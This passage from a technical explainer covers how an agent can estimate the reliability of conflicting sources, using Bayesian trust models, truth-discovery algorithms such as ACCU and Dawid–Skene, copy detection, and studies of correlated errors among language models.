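Asking the first site again provides less evidence. If an unreliable site generated its answer afresh each time, a repeated report would raise belief only to 35%, and if it returned a stored answer, belief should stay at 23%. Bovens and Hartmann prove that repeating a measurement with the same instrument is better than using a second one when (1 − r)(1 − a) is more than a half. Consistent answers then help to show that the instrument isn't producing them at random. That result rarely applies to software, which tends to repeat its mistakes. The corrupted code executor described earlier, for example, would have passed any consistency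 test.

The value of a matters as much as the value of r. Suppose the agent knows that the plane was diverted to one of 20 equally likely airports, and a site names Shannon. The claim's probability again starts at 5%, but a is now also only 5%, because an unreliable site choosing at random would name Shannon that often. If an unreliable site were less likely to name Shannon than the other airports, a might be just 1%.

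| a | Belief after one report | Trust after one report | Belief after two sites agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23% | 19% | 63% |
| 5% | 72% | 70% | 99.2% |
| 1% | 93% | 92% | 99.97% |

As a result, a claim that starts out less likely can overtake a more likely one when a second report agrees with the first. A claim that starts at 50%, with *a* also at 50%, reaches 85% after one report, compared with 72% for the Shannon claim. After two reports it reaches 97%, while the Shannon claim reaches 99.2%. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter in a book by Bovens and Hartmann, discusses this as "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which independent witnesses who agree on something unlikely can deserve more confidence than witnesses who agree on something likely.

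### Improbable claims and merely specific ones

Under the second formula, trust in the source rises if h is greater than a, falls if h is smaller, and stays the same if they are equal. An improbable claim is therefore a reason to distrust its source only if an unreliable source would assert it more often than it is true.

McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, illustrates the point with a lottery of 100 tickets and a witness who tells the truth 75% of the time. The witness announces that ticket 1 has won. Ticket 1 had only a 1% chance of winning, but so did every other ticket the witness could have named, so trust in the witness stays at 75%, and the probability that ticket 1 won rises from 1% to 75%. The likelihood ratio is 99 × 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 297, the same as in the formula for known accuracy.

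A second, equally truthful witness, who hasn't heard the first, now names ticket 2. This claim is improbable for a different reason, because the first witness's report has already made ticket 1 far more likely to have won than any other. Each of the two tickets now has a 43% chance of having won, and trust in each witness falls to 43%. If a third such witness also names ticket 2, its probability rises to 99.6%, and trust in the second witness rises above its original level.

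Some claims are improbable only because they are specific, while others are what McGrew calls improbable "by type". Meeting a neighbor with a collie named Daisy is no less likely than meeting one with a Pekingese named Ralph, although each is unlikely when described so exactly. Meeting a neighbor with an elephant is improbable by type. An agent should make the same distinction with tool results. A departure time four hours before the plane landed at that airport is a reason to doubt the database, but a time as specific as 18:32 is not.

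McGrew also criticizes the Bovens–Hartmann model. Hardly any real source is perfect, so a high value of r is nearly always wrong. Imperfect sources are not random either, because most of them try to report the truth and sometimes fail. The number a has to reflect both how many answers are possible and what the source is like, and the model provides no way to revise it. One could add that a single proven mistake reduces r to zero, since a reliable source in this model never errs. The model is still convenient for reasoning about a page the agent knows almost nothing about, but it is poorly suited to keeping a long-term record of a source.

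The assumption that errors fall evenly on all the false answers fails when a source has something to gain. McGrew gives the example of a lottery announcer whose brother owns ticket 1 and has threatened her. If she lies or errs when another ticket has won, there is a 40% chance that she names her brother's. Although her overall truthfulness is about 75%, her announcement of ticket 1 has a likelihood ratio of only 8.5 and an 8% chance of being true, compared with a ratio of about 490 and an 83% chance for ticket 2. An agent should likewise give more weight to a shop's statement that a rival is cheaper than to its claim that its own price is the lowest.

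### Whether to judge a source by what it says

In all these models, an agent trusts a source less after the source makes a type of claim the agent finds improbable. This works well if the agent's view is right, but if it is wrong, the agent comes to distrust the sources that could correct it.

People do judge a source's reliability by what it claims. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked participants to rate a source's reliability from 0 to 10, before and after reading one of its claims. For a bad cough, for example, one source recommended either drinking plenty (expected) or taking Valium (unexpected). Expected claims raised the ratings by an average of 0.45 points, and unexpected ones lowered them by 1.12. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different participants, the rise was similar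 (0.51), but the fall was only 0.20, too small to distinguish from no effect.

In a third experiment, 416 participants rated a neutral claim with no mention of reliability. Some had first read another claim by the same person. Those who had read an expected claim rated the neutral one 0.64 points higher than those who had read an unexpected one. So people seem to revise their trust without being asked to, although the effect is modest and doesn't show whether they are right to do it.

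Participants also became less inclined to believe a claim when the source was unreliable, such as a drug addict giving medical advice. The Bovens–Hartmann model can't explain this, because a random report should leave belief where it was. Collins and colleagues take it as support for a model by Staffan Angere and Erik Olsson, in which a source can be wrong more often than chance. (An experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch did find support for Bovens and Hartmann's account of how people revise their trust.)

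*Why Bayesian Agents Polarize* (Olsson, 2020) describes the Angere–Olsson model, in which an agent assigns a probability to every possible accuracy of a source, from 0% to 100%. After a report, the agent revises its belief in the claim using the average accuracy, weighted by these probabilities. It also raises the probabilities of high accuracies if it expected the report, and of low ones if it didn't. Once the average drops below 50%, the agent treats whatever the source says as evidence for the opposite.

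This can entrench a mistake. For example, an agent gives a true claim a 10% chance of being true. It expects a source to be right 67% of the time, and considers high accuracies more likely than low ones. The source then reports five times that the claim is true, each time from a fresh observation.

| Reports | Belief, revising after each report | Expected accuracy of the source | Belief, weighing all reports together |
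|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 67% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 55% | 18% |
| 2 | 21% | 47% | 25% |
| 3 | 19% | 41% | 31% |
| 4 | 14% | 36% | 36% |
| 5 | 8% | 31% | 40% |

By the third report the agent has stopped trusting the source, and each further report that the claim is true makes it more certain that the claim is false. An agent that starts out 50% confident in the claim is 99% confident after the same five reports.

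Simulated groups behave similarly. Olsson reports that other researchers tried 285 kinds of group in this model and that every kind polarized to some degree, most of them completely. Olsson concludes that polarization can be rational, since the agents follow Bayes' rule.

The last column of the table casts doubt on that conclusion. It shows the result of applying Bayes' rule to all the reports at once, given that they come from one source of unknown accuracy. Belief then rises steadily to 40%, and the agent that started at 50% reaches 86% instead of 99%. The two still disagree, but both have moved towards the truth. Revising after each report goes wrong because it treats belief and trust as independent, although the earlier reports have already linked them. To avoid this, an agent has to keep every past report and redo the calculation whenever a new one arrives, which is easy for a program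 with a log but hard for a person.

A related mistake is to discount the same report twice. In the diversion example, the website's report lowered trust in the website to 19%. If the agent then used that 19% to weigh the same report, its belief would be 7% instead of the correct 23%. Sometimes an agent should trust a source less after a surprising claim but still believe the claim more than it did before. McGrew similarly warns against using such formulas as an excuse for confirmation bias.

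Revising trust can't be the only cause of polarization, because the groups in the simulations Olsson discusses still polarized, only more slowly, when the researchers switched it off. Judging a claim by its source instead of its content doesn't necessarily help either. Stockholm University's *Polarization* (2026) describes a model by Fredrik Jansson and Anandi Hattiangadi in which people accept information according to who provides it, and the population often splits into two camps that disagree even on unrelated issues. But the people in that model mostly trust those who already share their opinions, so whom they trust still depends on their own beliefs, if less directly.

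The opposite policy, ignoring plausibility altogether, discards good evidence. If a website lists a 40-minute flight from London to New York, an agent should trust its other flight times less. The practical question is how much an agent gains by revising its trust when it has less evidence than this.

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, examined this with simulations. Each agent received ten reports on a yes/no question from one source, whose true accuracy ranged from 0% to 100% across simulations. One agent revised its trust in the source using the Angere–Olsson model, and another kept it fixed at 66%. The two were about equally accurate when they started with no view on the question. The same researchers later added an agent based on the Bovens–Hartmann model, which did no better. None of the agents could recognize a source that always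 lied, because its reports agreed with each other just as a truthful source's would.

When the agents knew in advance how often the answer was yes, revising trust helped noticeably with sources that were wrong more than half the time. But it did worse than fixed trust when the source was very accurate and the answer was nearly always yes or nearly always no, because the agents expected that answer so strongly that they almost ignored the reports.

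The simulations are a hard test because the agent can judge the source only by comparing its claims with the agent's own opinion on the question being asked. An agent with tools can often check what the source says on other questions, whose answers the agent knows from independent evidence. Large revisions of trust make sense after such a check, but much less so when the agent's only objection is that a claim doesn't match what a language model vaguely remembers.

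### Subject, date and stated confidence

A source's accuracy on other questions is useful evidence only if those questions are similar enough to the current one. Suppose a flight website is right about 95% of scheduled times but only 60% of actual departure times. With five possible false answers, the likelihood ratios are 95 and 7.5. An agent that averaged the two accuracies to 77.5% would use a ratio of 17 for everything, which is less than a fifth of the correct ratio for scheduled times and more than twice that for actual departure times.

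Philosophers call the choice of a suitable category the reference-class problem, and McGrew regards it as unsolved. A narrow category such as "actual departure times at small airports in winter" fits the question better than "flight information" but contains fewer past claims to learn from. If the source was right in eight out of ten such cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. On a yes/no question, the right response could then be anything from ignoring the source's claim to multiplying the odds that it is true by more than 30.

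A source's accuracy can also depend on how old its information is. The method of Dong and colleagues assumes facts that don't change, such as who wrote a book. But a website that copies an airline's schedule once a week may be almost perfect on the day it updates and poor six days later. A single accuracy figure for the site would hide this difference. An agent should record when each claim was made and what date it refers to, and measure accuracy for claims of a similar age. It should also give less weight to a tool's past accuracy after the tool has changed, for example when a sub-agent starts running on a different language model.

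Sources sometimes state how reliable they are. A sub-agent may write that it is 99% sure, and a web page may introduce its author as a leading expert. *Whom to trust?*, a psychological study of how people infer credibility, points out that a statement about a source's expertise can be as misleading as the message it comes with. The agent should treat such a statement as another claim and ask how much more often it accompanies true answers than false ones.

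Suppose a sub-agent is right 70% of the time on yes/no questions and adds "I am certain" to 90% of its true answers and 80% of its false ones. The phrase then has a likelihood ratio of 90 ÷ 80, or about 1.1, and raises the probability that an answer is true from 70% to only 72%. If the sub-agent used the phrase for 90% of its true answers but only 10% of its false ones, the ratio would be 9 and the probability would rise to 95%. The wording is the same in both cases, so the agent can tell them apart only by checking how often the sub-agent used the phrase in past answers that proved true and in those that proved false.

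## Estimating reliability from agreement between sources

To use log-odds weights, an agent needs to know how accurate each source is, but it rarely has correct answers to check the sources against. If it has a record of how often the sources agree with one another, it can, under certain assumptions, estimate each source's accuracy without knowing any correct answers.

### Three sources and no answer key

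Take three sources that have answered the same yes/no questions. They are right with probabilities r1, r2 and r3, whether the true answer is yes or no, and their errors are independent. Sources 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement rate = r1 × r2 + (1 − r1) × (1 − r2)

Doubling this rate and subtracting 1 gives a number, q12, that splits into one factor for each source:

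q12 = 2 × agreement rate − 1 = (2r1 − 1) × (2r2 − 1)

The other two pairs give q13 and q23 in the same way. Multiplying q12 by q13 and dividing by q23 removes sources 2 and 3 from the result:

(2r1 − 1)² = q12 × q13 ÷ q23

Suppose sources 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The three values of q are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, which makes the right-hand side 0.64. Its square root is 0.8, so r1 is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for source 2 and 0.7 for source 3.

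But 0.64 has a second square root, −0.8, which would make r1 equal to 0.1 and the other two accuracies 0.2 and 0.3. Three sources that are wrong 90%, 80% and 70% of the time agree as often as three that are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, because two wrong answers to a yes/no question match, as two right ones do. More data on how often the sources agree can't distinguish these two cases.

*Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran, 2014) uses an equivalent formula to rate crowd workers, who do small online tasks such as labeling images. It chooses the positive root by assuming that every worker is wrong less than half the time. Assuming this of most workers is enough. If one of three sources is usually wrong and the other two are usually right, it will disagree with each of them more often than not, so it can be identified.

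The method also needs many questions. If the agreement rates above came from 100 questions, the estimate for source 1 could easily be 15 percentage points off, and with 1,000 questions it could still be 5 points off. An agent with an answer key would get the same precision from about a seventh as many questions. The formula fails if source 2 or 3 is guessing, because q23 is then close to zero and dividing by it magnifies chance fluctuations.

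For this reason, Joglekar and colleagues calculate a confidence interval for each worker's error rate. They tested the intervals on people comparing sports photographs, people labeling images, and students grading one another's coursework. The workers didn't meet the method's assumptions, since they all did worse on hard tasks and their error rates differed between yes and no. Even so, the intervals contained the measured error rate about as often as they should have, or more often, except that the coursework intervals were slightly too narrow at confidence levels below 70%. The labeling test is weaker evidence than the other two because the researchers took the majority's answer as the truth.

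Hard questions cause only mild dependence between sources, and copying is worse. Suppose source 3 copies everything from source 2, and source 1 agrees with each of them 74% of the time. The formula then rates sources 2 and 3 at 100% instead of 80%, and source 1 at 74% instead of 90%.

*The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) criticizes earlier work for assuming independence too casually. It points out that if the errors on a test were independent, the formula would never produce an irrational number, since the share of questions that a source answered correctly is always a ratio of whole numbers. An agent could use this as a check, but not a very informative one, because even unconnected sources will almost always have slightly correlated errors on a finite test by chance.

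With more than three sources, an agent can apply the formula to many trios. To rate one crowd worker, *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) divides the others into pairs, adds the worker to each pair, and calculates an estimate from each trio. The workers don't all have to answer the same questions, as long as the members of each trio have enough questions in common. This suits an agent's sources, since an airline's database and an airport's website, for example, share only some flights.

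### Scoring answers and sources in turn

Most questions have more than two possible answers, and truth discovery methods usually handle them with the loop outlined in the first section. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, give the principle behind it: a source deserves trust if it often provides true information, and information is likely to be true if trusted sources provide it. The loop has four steps:

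1. Give every source the same weight.
2. For each question, add up the weights of the sources behind each answer. Then either pick the answer with the highest total or convert the totals into probabilities.
3. Give each source a new weight based on how well its answers did across all the questions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new weights until they barely change.

*Sources and Information Reliability Measures* (Elsaesser, 2023) gives an example with four sources and two questions. Source 1 says the capital of Brazil is Rio de Janeiro, and the other three say Brasilia. Sources 2 and 3 say the capital of Australia is Canberra, while 1 and 4 say Sydney. In the first round, Brasilia wins and Australia is a tie. Sources 2, 3 and 4 gain weight for answering Brasilia, so in the second round two trusted sources support Canberra and only one supports Sydney.

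The first round is a majority vote. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) shows this for a standard version of the loop, in which reliability estimates affect the answers only from the second round on. The method therefore depends on the first vote being right more often than not, the same assumption that settled the choice between the two square roots.

The loop also can't find a distinction that isn't in the claims. The survey illustrates truth discovery with three sources that give the birthplaces of six politicians:

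| Politician | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland |
| Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai |
| Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
| Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya |
| Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York |

Source 2 is right about all six. The six rows don't support the survey's claim that truth discovery picks Hawaii for Obama, where a majority vote wrongly picks Kenya. Sources 2 and 3 each agree with source 1 once and with each other three times, so a method that starts them with equal weights will keep their weights equal. Kenya, backed by sources 1 and 3, then beats Hawaii as long as source 1 has any positive weight. The method would need more questions or outside knowledge to pick Hawaii.

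### How four methods differ

The best-known methods differ mainly in how they calculate support for an answer and how many numbers they use to describe a source. In *Truth Discovery Algorithms*, Attia Waguih and Berti-Équille (2014) reimplemented twelve of them, including TruthFinder (2008).

TruthFinder starts from the chance that all the sources behind an answer are wrong. If two independent sources are each right 80% of the time, that chance is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The method takes logarithms so that it can add instead of multiply:

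score of an answer = −(sum of log(1 − trust) over the sources that give it)

It then lets similar answers support each other. For example, if one bookshop lists two authors for a book, that adds some support to another shop's list of the same two plus a third. Finally, it converts each score to a confidence between 0 and 1 and sets each source's new trust to the average confidence of its claims. However, strong support for one answer doesn't lower the confidence of its rivals, so two contradictory answers can both score highly.

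ACCU, the method of Dong and colleagues, avoids this by making the probabilities of the competing answers add up to 1. It uses the log-odds weight from the previous section, log(nA ÷ (1 − A)), and re-estimates a source's accuracy A as the average probability of its claims. A later variant, POPACCU, drops the assumption that the n false answers are equally likely and estimates from the data how common each one is. As a result, when several sources make the same popular mistake, their agreement raises that answer's probability less.

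A single accuracy figure can't describe a source that makes one kind of mistake more often than another. The status website in the first section, for instance, listed 90% of cancelled flights as cancelled, but also listed 5% of the others as cancelled. The Dawid–Skene model handles such sources by using, for every possible true answer, a separate set of probabilities for what a source will say. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed it for errors in patient records, where nobody knows the patient's true response.

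The model estimates these probabilities by expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between two steps. Toloka's documentation for its *DawidSkene* software describes the steps for crowd workers, but they work the same way for websites. The expectation step uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each answer is to be true, given the current error rates and the overall frequency of each answer. The maximization step treats those probabilities as fractional counts. If a flight has an 80% chance of having been cancelled and a site listed it as cancelled, the listing counts as 0.8 of a correct report and 0.2 of a false alarm. The totals over all flights give the site's new error rates.

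Dawid and Skene call this procedure slow but sure. It can still settle on a local optimum instead of the best overall solution, and it needs a lot of data. With five possible answers, the model has to estimate 20 numbers for each source, far too many for a source that an agent has consulted a dozen times. The "one-coin" version that Berti-Equille uses has only one accuracy per source, like ACCU.

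All of this assumes that each question has only one true answer. If a book has three authors and a shop names only the first, ACCU compares whole lists and marks the shop wrong, just as it would if the shop had named someone who didn't write the book. The Latent Truth Model, from 2012, splits the list into separate statements ("this person wrote this book"), each of which can be true or false. It describes a source by its sensitivity, the share of true statements it includes, and its specificity, the share of false ones it leaves out. The shop has perfect specificity but a sensitivity of a third. An agent should therefore believe the name the shop lists without concluding that the book has no other authors.

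The Latent Truth Model accepts every statement with a probability above 50%, so a question can end up with several answers or none. It estimates these probabilities by labelling the statements true or false at random, redrawing each label many times based on the others, and averaging the results. Attia Waguih and Berti-Équille found that the results varied so much that they averaged 100 runs. The model also has nine settings, and on bookshop data its average precision, the share of accepted statements that were true, ranged from about 72% to 86% depending on how they chose the settings. They could pick good settings because they had correct answers for some of the books, which an agent usually doesn't have.

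### When the first vote is wrong

The table of five computer scientists' employers, in which S4 and S5 copied from S3, shows how badly the loop can go wrong. With all five sources, the first vote gets three of the five rows wrong. Scoring each source by how many of its answers won the vote then gives nearly the reverse of the true order:

| Source | Actual accuracy | Score after the first vote |
|---|---|---|
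| S1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| S2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| S3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| S4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| S5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The second round makes the error worse. BEA, the wrong employer for Carey, had three of five votes (60%) in the first round. With the new scores as weights, it has 2.8 out of 3.4 (82%).

Using probabilities instead of picking winners doesn't help. If ACCU starts with every source at 80% accuracy and five possible false answers per question, it rates S1 at 42% and S3 at 98% after one round. Dewitt's true employer, MSR, has a probability of 4.8% in the first round and less than one in 100,000 in the second. A user who saw only the final result would think the evidence against MSR was overwhelming.

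The same loop gets all five rows right when it uses only S1, S2 and S3. Only Carey's row is tied, and the loop correctly breaks the tie in favor of S1, whose answer won in all four other rows, compared with three for S2 and two for S3. Dong and colleagues therefore say a method must look for copying from the first round, before a much-copied source can dominate the vote.

Methods that estimate reliability from agreement can start from bad estimates even without copying, if most sources are wrong. Attia Waguih and Berti-Équille generated artificial data in which 20% of the sources were always right and 80% were always wrong. When the questions had only a few competing answers, most methods did worse than guessing, with a precision between 10% and 40%. They did better with more competing answers, presumably because the false claims were spread more thinly. When the proportions were reversed,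 nearly every method was almost always right, as was a plain vote.

### Results on real data

The case for estimating reliability rests on data between these extremes, where the majority vote is mostly right and the sources differ in quality. Dong and colleagues tested ACCU on author lists from 877 online bookshops, which had 24,364 listings for 1,263 books. They checked the results against the covers of 100 randomly chosen books. A majority vote got 71 right, and ACCU got 79 right after 23 rounds. Correcting for copying improved the results further.

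ACCU's estimates of reliability were less accurate than its answers might suggest. For 46 shops with more than ten books in the sample, its estimate of a shop's accuracy differed from the measured figure by 9.6 percentage points on average. The estimates were also too high on average, at 62% against a measured 54%. Some of the difference is noise, since the measured accuracy of a shop with a dozen books is uncertain.

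The stock and flight data from 2011, described in the first section, allowed a wider comparison. Li and colleagues ran voting and 15 other methods on a month of data from each subject. The table gives the average share of items that a selection of these methods got right:

| Method | Stocks | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 92.2% | 88.7% |
| TruthFinder | 93.0% | 81.8% |
| ACCU | 92.2% | 89.3% |
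| ACCU with a separate accuracy for each type of item, and support from similar values | 94.1% | 95.6% |
| POPACCU | 91.2% | 97.2% |
| 2-Estimates, which also counts claims against rival answers | 91.0% | 63.9% |
| ACCU with a correction for copying | 88.4% | 98.7% |

The correction for copying did best on flights but worse than voting on stocks, where it wrongly classified sites that reported nearly identical correct numbers as copies of each other.

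The 96% average that Li and colleagues give for these methods, quoted in the first section, seems to combine only the best result on stocks (94.1%) and the best on flights (98.7%). All 16 methods together averaged 91% on stocks and 87% on flights, slightly worse than a plain vote. An agent that chose a method without knowing which would suit its data could therefore expect no improvement over a plain vote.

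The weak point was estimating how much to trust each site. On one day of flight data, TruthFinder got 95.7% of items right when the researchers supplied each site's measured accuracy, but only 79.3% when it had to estimate the accuracies itself. Voting got 86.4%. All 15 methods beat voting when given the measured accuracies, but 11 did worse than voting when they used their own estimates. The measured accuracies came from the same answer key that the researchers used for scoring, which somewhat inflates the first set of results. But the gap is far too large for this to explain fully, and the researchers attribute it to groups of inaccurate sites that shared their data.

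Using more sources didn't always help. On one day of stock data, the best method was right on 93% of the items, the same as the best single website. When the researchers added websites one at a time, starting with the best, most methods peaked at the fifth site for stocks and the ninth for flights, then declined. An agent that already knows a few good sources may do better to consult only those than to collect every claim it can find and rely on a method to pick out the true ones.

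Small differences between methods in such tests mean little. Fang, Sheng and colleagues (2017) point out in *From Appearance to Essence* that researchers usually have correct answers for less than 10% of the items. In artificial data where they knew every answer, they couldn't rank twelve methods correctly until the answer key covered about 60% of the items. The number of answers in the key probably matters more than the percentage of items it covers, though. A score of 79% on 100 random books has a margin of error of about 8 points, whether the full collection has 1,000 books or a million.

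Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. Dong and colleagues report a precision of 71% for voting on the same bookshops, while Attia Waguih and Berti-Équille report 98% because they counted individual claims instead of complete author lists.

Since no method works best in every case, some researchers have asked what properties any sensible method should have. Elsaesser extends a set of such properties that Joseph Singleton and Richard Booth proposed in 2022. One of these properties is that, when there is only one question, the strength of an answer should depend on how many sources assert it. An agent with three claims about one flight and no record of the sources is in this position, so a method with this property would take a vote.

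### Letting a language model merge the claims

An agent could skip these algorithms and ask its own language model which claims to believe. Kucuk, Paton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models*, using data about books, films and flights. Each prompt listed various sources' claims about one item, such as a book's authors, and asked for the correct value or values.

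They compared the models against voting, voting weighted by estimated reliability, the Latent Truth Model, and DART, which estimates a source's reliability separately for each subject. The F1 scores below combine the share of returned values that are correct with the share of correct values that the method returned. A perfect score is 1.

| Data | Best older method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet |
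|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.696 | 0.782 | 0.777 | 0.798 |
| Films | 0.796 | 0.817 | 0.739 | 0.804 |
| Flights | 0.821 | 0.912 | 0.812 | 0.336 |

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, beat the older methods on all three. The comparison favors the model a little, because the researchers tried 16 prompts with it and the table shows the best result, while the older methods ran with their default settings. On books, prompts that mentioned books and authors scored between 0.73 and 0.78, but prompts with neutral words such as "entity" and "attribute" scored between 0.38 and 0.53, well below the best older method. Neutral prompts also lost on films, though not on flights.

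The other two models were given the prompt that had worked best for GPT-4o-mini, and their results were uneven. Claude Sonnet scored low on flights mostly because of missing answers. It returned only 22% of the correct values, but 77% of the values it returned were correct. The prompt or the output format seems a more likely cause than its judgment of the sources.

Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, since information about books, films and flight schedules is widely available online, as are these test datasets. Kucuk and colleagues checked this for flights by replacing identifiers such as AA-1007-MIA-PHX with labels like FLIGHT-001. The best score fell only from 0.912 to 0.905, which suggests that the model wasn't relying much on memorized answers.

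But memorized facts would have helped least with flights. A model might reproduce an airline's timetable from its training data, but it is unlikely to reproduce the gate a plane used on a particular day in December 2011. It is much more likely to name a film's director correctly when the prompt gives the title and year, and the researchers ran no such check on films or books. The results on those two datasets therefore can't show how well a model would judge claims about subjects missing from its training data.

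Part of the models' advantage also came from recognizing equivalent values rather than judging which claims were true. Websites write the same departure time in many ways, with or without the date or time zone, and the older methods counted these as different answers. Voting on the flight data had a precision of only 73% in this test, compared with 86% to 89% in the study by Li and colleagues, who converted the values to a common format and ignored differences of up to ten minutes. An agent could get this benefit by having a language model standardize the claims before passing them to an ordinary truth discovery method. Kucuk and colleagues didn't test this combination.

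A prompt about a single flight also doesn't show which sites are usually right. The model can count the claims, recognize a familiar source such as the airline's own website, and notice an implausible time, but it can't tell that an obscure site has been right about the last 200 flights. The agent would have to keep a record across many questions, estimate each site's reliability from it, and give the model those estimates along with the claims.

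## Detecting copied claims and shared errors

An agent that estimates reliability from agreement will overrate sources that copy from one another, as happened with S3, S4 and S5 in the table of computer scientists' employers. The agent can't detect the copying just by counting how often two sources agree, because accurate sources also agree most of the time. For example, S1 and S2 give the same employer for three of the five researchers, although neither copied from the other.

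### What shared mistakes reveal

Shared false answers are much better evidence. A question has one true answer but many false ones, so two independent sources will often both find the true answer but seldom make the same mistake. Dong and colleagues built a Bayesian test on this idea. Take two sources with accuracies A1 and A2, and assume again that independent errors spread evenly over n false answers. A copier takes its answer from the other source with probability c and otherwise finds its own. For one question, the probabilities are:

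| What the agent sees | If the sources are independent | If source 2 copies from source 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same true answer | A1 × A2 | c × A1 + (1 − c) × A1 × A2 |
| Same false answer | (1 − A1) × (1 − A2) ÷ n | c × (1 − A1) + (1 − c) × (1 − A1) × (1 − A2) ÷ n |
| Different answers | D, which is 1 minus the two probabilities above | (1 − c) × D |

The agent multiplies these probabilities over all the questions that both sources answered. It does this three times: assuming independence (L0), assuming that source 2 copied from source 1 (L1), and assuming the reverse (L2). If it starts with a 50% probability that the sources are independent and no idea which one would be the copier, Bayes' rule gives:

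P(independent) = L0 ÷ (L0 + (L1 + L2) ÷ 2)

Here is the calculation for two pairs from the table of employers, with five possible false answers and c = 0.8:

| | S1 and S2 | S3 and S4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracies | 97% and 60% | 40% and 40% |
| Same true answer | 3 | 2 |
| Same false answer | 0 | 3 |
| Different answers | 2 | 0 |
| L0 | 0.582³ × D² = 0.197D² | 0.16² × 0.072³ = 0.0000096 |
| L1 | 0.892³ × (0.2D)² = 0.028D² | 0.352² × 0.494³ = 0.015 |
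| L2 | 0.596³ × (0.2D)² = 0.008D² | 0.015 |
| P(independent) | 0.91 | 0.0006 |

(*Data Fusion* works through the first pair and states that c is 0.2, but its calculation uses 0.8. With 0.2, the probability would be only 0.56.)

Each mistake that S3 and S4 share multiplies the odds of copying by about seven. Each true answer that S1 and S2 share multiplies the odds by at most 1.5, and each disagreement divides them by five.

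A shared mistake is stronger evidence of copying when there are more possible wrong answers. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with 50 possible false answers, in which two websites that are each right 20% of the time both name Atlantic City as the capital of New Jersey. That shared error multiplies the odds of copying by about 49. When the same two sites correctly name Phoenix as the capital of Arizona, the odds go up fivefold, because sources that are usually wrong rarely both find the true answer independently. A true answer shared by two sites that are 99% accurate multiplies the odds by only 1.01.

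If one wrong answer is especially tempting, unconnected sources will share it and look as if they copied each other. The difference matters less to an agent than it seems, since sources that make the same mistakes shouldn't count as separate votes, whether or not they copied.

The test is also poor at identifying which source copied the other. S5 copied from S3, and the same calculation puts the chance that they are independent below 1%. But it makes S3 the slightly more likely copier, by 55% to 45%.

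### Reducing a copier's vote

Ignoring copiers altogether would discard whatever they found or corrected themselves. Dong and colleagues instead keep the part of each vote that is probably independent. They go through the sources behind an answer one at a time, and multiply each source's vote by the following factor for every source they have already counted:

1 − c × (probability that one of the two copied from the other)

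For BEA, S3 comes first and gets a full vote. S4 gets 1 − 0.8 × 0.9994, or about 0.2 of a vote. S5's vote is multiplied by about 0.2 for each of the other two sources, so it gets 0.04. Together, the three sources have 1.24 votes instead of 3.

The same three sources list the wrong employers for Dewitt and Halevy, but S1 and S2 now outvote them on both with a combined 1.93 votes. For Carey, BEA still leads UCI by 1.24 votes to 1, so the agent also needs the sources' accuracies. Multiplying each source's log-odds weight by its independent fraction gives a likelihood ratio of 162 for UCI and about 4 for BEA.

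This calculation assumed that the agent already knew how accurate the sources were and which shared answers were false. Normally it has to estimate both, and Dong and colleagues use a loop called ACCUCOPY to do this. Each round estimates who copies from whom, then which answers are true, then how accurate each source is. The loop tests for copying before it takes any vote because otherwise S3 and S4 would appear to share five true answers. An agent that then took both sources to be 99% accurate would put the probability that they are independent at 49%, almost the same as its starting estimate.

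The correction improved the results on the 100 books from the previous section:

| Method | Books with the right authors |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71 |
| ACCU, which estimates accuracy but ignores copying | 79 |
| COPY, which detects copying but treats all shops as equally accurate | 83 |
| ACCUCOPY | 87 |
| ACCUCOPY with support from similar values | 89 |

Detecting copying helped more than estimating accuracy. A sample of 100 books is small, but the researchers also looked up all 143 books on which ACCUCOPY and the vote disagreed. ACCUCOPY was right on 119 of them, the vote on 15, and neither on 9.

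Ten bookshops each appeared to have been copied by more than ten others, but a vote among those ten got only 58% of the books right. An agent therefore shouldn't treat wide copying as a sign of quality.

The test needs a lot of overlap between sources. Of about 385,000 pairs of bookshops, fewer than 1% had ten or more books in common. Among those pairs, ACCUCOPYSIM, the last method in the table, found 508 that were likely dependent. An agent can't run the test without a history of its sources' answers to other questions.

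### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models can share errors without copying each other's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models tested on a second set of questions with more options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

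Models sometimes make the same error because a wrong option is tempting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, often for this reason.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more of their errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. The most extreme pair that Kim and colleagues mention is Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3. Both models were wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. By the logic of the copying test, this is overwhelming evidence of a link, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link.

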